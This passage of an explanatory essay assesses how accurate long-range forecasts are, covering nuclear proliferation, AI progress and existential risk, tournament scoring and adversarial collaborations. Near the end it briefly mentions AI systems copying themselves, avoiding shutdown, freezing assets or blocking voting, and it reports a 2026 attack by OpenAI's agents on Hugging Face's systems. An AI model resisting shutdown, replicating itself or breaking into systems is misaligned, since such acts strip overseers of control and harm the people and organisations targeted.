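| Wrong forecasts among those above 50%, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| Wrong forecasts among those above 50%, borders | 24% | 27% |

The experts were better than other people at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to borders. Their confident warnings about new nuclear powers were wrong about half as often as other people's, so they didn't do better simply by warning more often. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later.

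Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the experts overestimated it by less. Forecasts of border changes were too low on average. The difference may be because building a bomb requires known materials and machinery, which specialists can track, while the politics behind border changes follows no comparably reliable rules.

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. The nuclear experts' average Brier score rose from 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones, although that was still much better than the 0.12 they would have scored by always predicting no change. On borders, the error grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and estimated that after a little more than 50 years, border forecasts would do no better than always answering 50%, while nuclear forecasts would still do better than that after 100 years.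 Both estimates extrapolate far beyond three data points, so they are only suggestive.

Combining people's forecasts helped most at the longest range. The average of many forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's, and on 25-year forecasts a simple average did slightly better than a more complex method. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialist knowledge makes people's forecasts differ over 5 or 10 years, but that much of their disagreement over 25 years is random error, which averaging removes.

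The paper acknowledges that the study has serious limitations. The groups were small, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to choose between 0 and 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear results rest on only three new nuclear powers. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and time horizon as separate cases, but many involve the same countries and events.

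Sceptics can also object that the researchers chose subjects that change slowly and a fairly calm period of history. Tetlock and colleagues looked only at the hard cases, leaving out easy ones such as Sweden, and found that the experts still led. They also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, which slightly increased the experts' lead. But they concede that the experts' success on one subject doesn't show that long-range forecasting works in general.

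### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, Tetlock also asked participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts' average answers were 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. The other participants' averages were 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts had better (lower) Brier scores, at 0.01 compared with 0.06.

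This is weaker evidence of skill than the results on new nuclear powers. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always scores best, even if the forecaster knew nothing. Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better, but only because they had given lower probabilities. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 compared with 0.73.

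The experts' forecasts were, however, more consistent across time periods. Their 10-year and 100-year forecasts both imply a risk of about 0.5% a year. The others' forecasts imply about 1.4% a year for the first decade but only about 0.5% a year over the century. A forecaster could have good reasons to expect the risk to fall, but people also commonly raise their estimates too little when asked about a longer period.

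### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and another gives it 10%. If nothing happens, the first had put the chance of a quiet decade at 99% and the second at 90%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecaster over the other, is

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

After the quiet decade, a reader who began by trusting them equally should think there is a 52% chance that the first is right, up from 50%.

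More questions provide more evidence. If the two forecasters gave the same figures for 20 independent catastrophes and none happened, the ratio would be 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, and the reader's confidence in the first forecaster would be 87%. But each catastrophe that happens favours the second forecaster by 10 to 1, because that forecaster thought it ten times as likely. If one of the 20 happens and the other 19 don't, the combined evidence favours the second forecaster by about 1.6 to 1.

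Twenty quiet questions are weaker evidence if the risks are correlated. Suppose both forecasters accept the earlier model's 20% chance of a turbulent world. The first gives each catastrophe a 3.4% chance in a turbulent world and 0.4% in a calm one, while the second keeps the model's 34% and 4%. Their overall forecasts are still 1% and 10%, but 20 quiet questions now favour the first by only about 2.4 to 1, because both forecasters can explain most of the quiet by saying that the world was calm. If the 20 catastrophes could only happen all together or not at all, the ratio would be 1.1 to 1, the same as for one question.

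The evidence is even weaker for smaller probabilities. About 255 independent questions would have to pass without a catastrophe before the results favoured, by 10 to 1, a forecaster who always says 0.1% over one who always says 1%. Many disagreements about extinction involve probabilities this small.

Lugar's survey is a stronger test because its figures were high. Suppose a sceptic had given each of the survey's four types of attack a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and treat the risks as independent. If none of them happened, the evidence favours the sceptic over the experts' mean forecasts by about 4 to 1. If the Damascus attack counts as chemical terrorism, it instead favours the experts by about 2 to 1. One disputed case therefore matters more than the other three questions combined. The same would be true of Rees and Pinker's bet if they had given probabilities.

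The choice of scoring rule also affects how much a rare event counts. A forecaster who says 1% scores better than one who says 10% on each question where no catastrophe happens. Under the Brier score, one catastrophe cancels the lead gained on about 17 such questions. Under a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, one catastrophe cancels the lead from about 24, as the likelihood ratio implies. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it penalises people more for dismissing a disaster that then happens.

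A period without a catastrophe can also be luck. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%. At the smaller risk it is almost 100%, so the absence of war favours the smaller risk by less than 4 to 1.

### Warnings that change what happens

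A forecast of disaster may turn out wrong because people act on it. Lugar had long supported programmes to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and 79% of his respondents thought their own countries spent too little on preventing the spread of dangerous weapons. If governments then improved security, they may have prevented an attack. But the same defence could apply to every failed warning, so anyone making it needs evidence of what the governments did and how much it lowered the risk.

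Gordon and Helmer considered a related objection, that a forecaster can't give a correct probability if publishing it changes the outcome. They answered that at least one figure usually remains correct after publication. Suppose the risk of war is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and f(x) is the risk after someone publishes a forecast of x:

f(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x

A published forecast of 30% would be too high, because it would lower the risk to 15%. A forecast of 20% would lower the risk to 20%. In practice nobody knows how much a forecast would change the risk, but the example shows that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate. Gordon and Helmer also asked for forecasts of war with and without new policies, and the median participant thought that the policies they favoured would cut the ten-year risk of war by a quarter.

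### Which forecasts people remember

The available cases are a biased sample of what experts thought. Lugar's survey attracted attention partly because a prominent senator published alarming numbers. A survey that put every risk at 1% would have received little news coverage, and few people would now check whether it was right. Remembered forecasts may therefore be more alarming than typical ones, which would make experts look less accurate than they are. But people also look for someone who predicted a disaster after it happens, which biases the sample in experts' favor.

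Researchers also choose which old forecasts to score. Tetlock and colleagues write that few people expected to find any skill 25 years ahead, so the original project included such questions only occasionally. They credit another researcher's encouragement for the article's existence. Other people may have similar sets of forecasts that were never scored, and nobody knows whether those would prove more or less accurate.

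Many old forecasts can't be checked. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that some are too imprecise to score, while others depend on information that is secret, unreliable or no longer collected. One forecast that can be checked, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The RAND panel's 1964 forecast of about 5.1 billion was much further off. But population changes slowly and governments count it regularly, so success in forecasting it is poor evidence about forecasts of war or disease.

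Scoring extinction forecasts favors people who gave low probabilities, because the forecasts can only be scored if someone survives. Better record-keeping can't remove this bias. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds like this one, each with a 10% chance of extinction this century. In about 100 of them, a forecaster who said 10% would score better than one who said 1%, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. In the other 900 or so, people survive and the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score, even though 10% was the correct probability.

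The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, the rest could still compare the forecasts with what happened, although they might have lost many of the records.

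## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run estimates to trust?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament made both short-run and long-run forecasts, so researchers can check whether the people who were most accurate about the next few years also took a particular view of the next 80. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

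Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have put them near the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

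Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula must have done badly on the AI questions, because test scores rose sharply, so its success came from the other questions. Open Philanthropy notes that most older long-range forecasts can't be compared with a baseline, which makes it hard to tell whether a good record reflects skill or easy questions.

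The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, or about as accurate as the person ranked 16th out of 100. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend. Pooling many people's forecasts therefore helps a reader more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

### Errors in both directions

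Both groups underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The tests are MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
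|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

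In all six cases the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. Their forecasts were therefore less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which helps to explain why the two groups got similar overall scores despite their different expectations. If half of the 38 questions had been about AI tests, the experts would probably have scored better overall.

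### Accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no consistent pattern in the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants who feared AI most were about as accurate on short-run questions as those who dismissed the danger.

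This result rules out one easy way to settle the dispute, which would be to ignore whichever side had made careless forecasts. But it is weaker evidence that skill and long-run views are really unrelated, because scores on 38 questions reflect luck as well as skill. Suppose that better forecasters do tend to give lower estimates of AI risk, with a correlation of −0.4 between skill and the estimate, but that skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be

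−0.4 × √0.25 = −0.2

With 100 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.2 in size to be statistically significant, so researchers would miss a true correlation of about that size half the time. The 38 questions also provide less information than 38 independent questions would, because some of the answers are related. For example, faster AI progress than expected would raise the scores on several tests at once.

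The narrow range of skill in the tournament makes any relationship between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates harder to find. Nearly everyone who took part was either a proven forecaster or a specialist. In the same way, entrance exam scores predict little about the grades of students who all passed easily. The public scored much lower, so the questions could distinguish large differences in skill, but the disagreement over AI is mostly among people of similar skill.

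Questions about test scores two or three years ahead may also require different knowledge from questions about extinction. In Tetlock's long-range study, people who were better than others at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons were not necessarily better at forecasting border changes. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's participants agreed significantly more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. The more similar two people's short-run forecasts are, the less their accuracy can show about whose long-run forecasts to trust.

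### Should the superforecasters raise their estimates of AI risk?

The superforecasters' errors on AI are a good reason to doubt their view of how fast it develops. The four results in the table favour the experts' forecasts of AI's abilities over the superforecasters'. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they certainly are not. If a single fact, such as unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, decided all four, the ratio would be closer to 2.5 to 1.

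The LEAP experts thought an AI catastrophe much more likely with rapid progress than with slow progress, so someone who learns that AI is moving faster than they expected has some reason to raise their estimate of the risk. The superforecasters' errors on AI may also reflect a habit of expecting slow change, which works well on most questions but could fail on the kind of technology that would be most dangerous.

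The case against a large increase is that AI can be very capable without killing a tenth of humanity. Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. A single person with those two views could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then, because

0.225 × 1% = 0.225%

If this person doubled that chance to 45% because of the olympiad and other results, their estimate for extinction would rise to about 0.45%. Even if they were certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would rise only to 1%, well below the 6% that the experts gave on the same assumption.

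A later study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, supports this point. It describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The median chance they gave that AI would exceed human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. Yet the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by then at 0.12%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. Since both groups already expected AI to become powerful this century, more evidence that it will couldn't close much of the gap between them.

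The experts also underestimated AI progress, though by less than the superforecasters did. If surprising progress is a reason to raise estimates of harm, it applies to both groups, so both could raise their estimates and remain far apart. A modest increase in the superforecasters' estimates seems justified, perhaps by a factor of two to four. A larger increase would need evidence about what powerful AI systems do or how well people control them.

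### How forecasts of AI have done since

Forecasters have continued to shift towards expecting faster progress. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey a year before. But the AI Futures Project found that progress was somewhat slower than its *AI 2027* scenario had predicted, so not every recent forecast was too cautious.

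In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast METR's end-of-year record for the longest software task AI can complete with 80% success. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. In May, the record roughly doubled to 3 hours and 6 minutes, passing the public's forecast for December and coming within half an hour of the other two. METR's figures jump whenever it tests a new model, so the rise looks this fast partly because of when the test took place.

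The experts' median date for 8-hour tasks was 2030. Combined with their forecast for the end of 2026, this implies that task length would double in about seven months during 2026 and then take well over two years to double again. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions. The superforecasters expected 8-hour tasks in 2028 and the public in 2037.

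The panel also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months.

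When people keep revising a forecast in the same direction, they are probably reacting too slowly. Someone who expects to predict an earlier date next year has a reason to predict an earlier one now. But a few revisions in one direction can happen by chance. Most panel members also barely changed their view of AI's impact. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

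### Scoring people on one another's answers

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method that the tournament used for its long-run questions. Proven forecasters are divided into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. If all the forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, their best way to win is to look for it too.

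The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to give an answer that takes no research. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all research the question and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any research. In either case, nobody could gain by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard can prevent the second outcome, provided the prize is large enough and the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

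That last condition is the weak point for AI risk. In their model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. The best answer is a weighted average,

f = (α × t + π × m) / (α + π)

where t is the forecaster's own estimate of the truth, m is the answer they expect from others, α is how much they care about the truth and π is the size of the prize. When t and m are the same, the prize does no harm. But if someone believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1% and gives both aims equal weight, the best answer is 5.5%. The tournament avoided this by asking people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's.

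Private information causes a similar problem, because nobody gains by using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But team size doesn't help when both sides know an argument and disagree about how convincing it is, as they do with AI.

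To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar outcomes for the end of that month. They told one group that it could win prizes for accuracy, a second that it could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would go to people at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also took into account how wide a range people gave, the group trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. The study shows that for forecasts a few weeks ahead, the method can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring when they have good reason to trust the panel. It can't show the same for forecasts about 2100, because no panel has a record that long.

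In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or sets of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the results, such as the small benefit of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

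The forecasters expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 if there were no new policies, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the toll had reached almost 317,000 by late September. Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that both teams share, so close agreement among superforecasters about AI risk doesn't show that they are right. Seven of the 19 participants who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, although usually not by much.

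In the tournament, the experts who were best at predicting other people's answers (measured by reciprocal scores) gave lower estimates of AI risk, but those who were most accurate about short-run events did not. A reader who weights forecasters by skill therefore has to decide which kind of skill matters, and there are no long-run results to settle that. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes a more limited case for such methods, arguing that even modest improvements in judgement over one to five years would be worth a great deal, given the number of lives at stake.

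### Questions that would separate rival views

Researchers can also look for events that would happen soon and change people's minds about the distant future. The usefulness of such a question depends on how much the answer would change a forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose someone puts extinction from AI at 1%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise this to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%. The average change is

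0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points

An event that would raise the estimate to 50% sounds more important, but if it has only a 0.1% chance of happening, the average change is about 0.1 points.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Conditional Trees* to find better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the interviews into 75 questions, and asked eight forecasters how the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. They then compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

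Even the best questions were not very informative in absolute terms. McCaslin and colleagues expressed each question's score as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from knowing whether AI causes extinction. The top question, on large-scale deaths from AI by 2050 followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. The best question for 2030 scored 3.6%. It was on whether AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of its adults from voting. The best of the popular questions scored under 0.3%.

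These scores came from only eight superforecasters, all fairly sceptical of AI risk. They cared most about concrete harm, while the experts also cared whether developers had aligned AI with human goals. Good news about alignment could therefore reassure the experts without affecting the superforecasters, whose views had never depended on it. The study can't show whether the difference comes from the superforecasters' scepticism or their training, because all its experts were highly concerned about AI.

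### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The 2023 project that paired sceptics with concerned experts was designed to find out why the tournament had changed so few minds. Participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

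Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor do different expectations about the next few years explain much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best questions due to resolve by 2030 is whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Questions about AI's economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were weaker tests. This is another reason not to treat the olympiad gold medal as evidence about catastrophe.

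The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When they considered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including very low human well-being and a large fall in population, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one and the sceptics 30%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about speed. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would show that the concerned group had been too pessimistic about the timing, but the sceptics would still see a substantial risk after that.

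The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species had driven others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. One reader of the study suggested that this difference was unavoidable, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that should count heavily against it.

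That reply would be stronger if we knew that people who forecast short-run questions well also forecast unprecedented ones well, but the tournament's scores don't show this. The study also had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed strongly, so it probably exaggerates how rarely discussion changes minds in general. Its sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may be such a demonstration, although breaking into another company's systems is different from an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown.

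### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of tournament questions will test forecasts about eight years ahead. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the organisers will also award prizes for accuracy on them. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the main ones:

| Subject | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| AI | Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists; the date of the first publicly known advanced AI |
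| Economy | American spending on computer research; labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; software and information services as a share of US output |
| Climate | Global temperature; the cost of green hydrogen; direct air capture of carbon dioxide; the share of electricity from solar and wind |
| Other risks | International public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths; use of nuclear weapons that causes significant casualties |

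Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say yes by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, since both groups thought "no" much more likely. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be even weaker evidence, favouring the superforecasters over the AI experts by about 1.003 to 1.

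The economic questions may be more useful for separating views about AI, because they measure its effects outside laboratory tests. A large fall in labour force participation that wasn't caused by ageing or a recession would be hard to reconcile with the view that capable AI changes society slowly. Most of the questions in the 2023 project also resolve in 2030, but their answers are likely to be correlated. For example, AI that seeks power is more likely if AI can already write and deploy other AI systems. The forecasters said how each result on its own would change their minds, but the researchers don't know how the forecasters would react to several at once.
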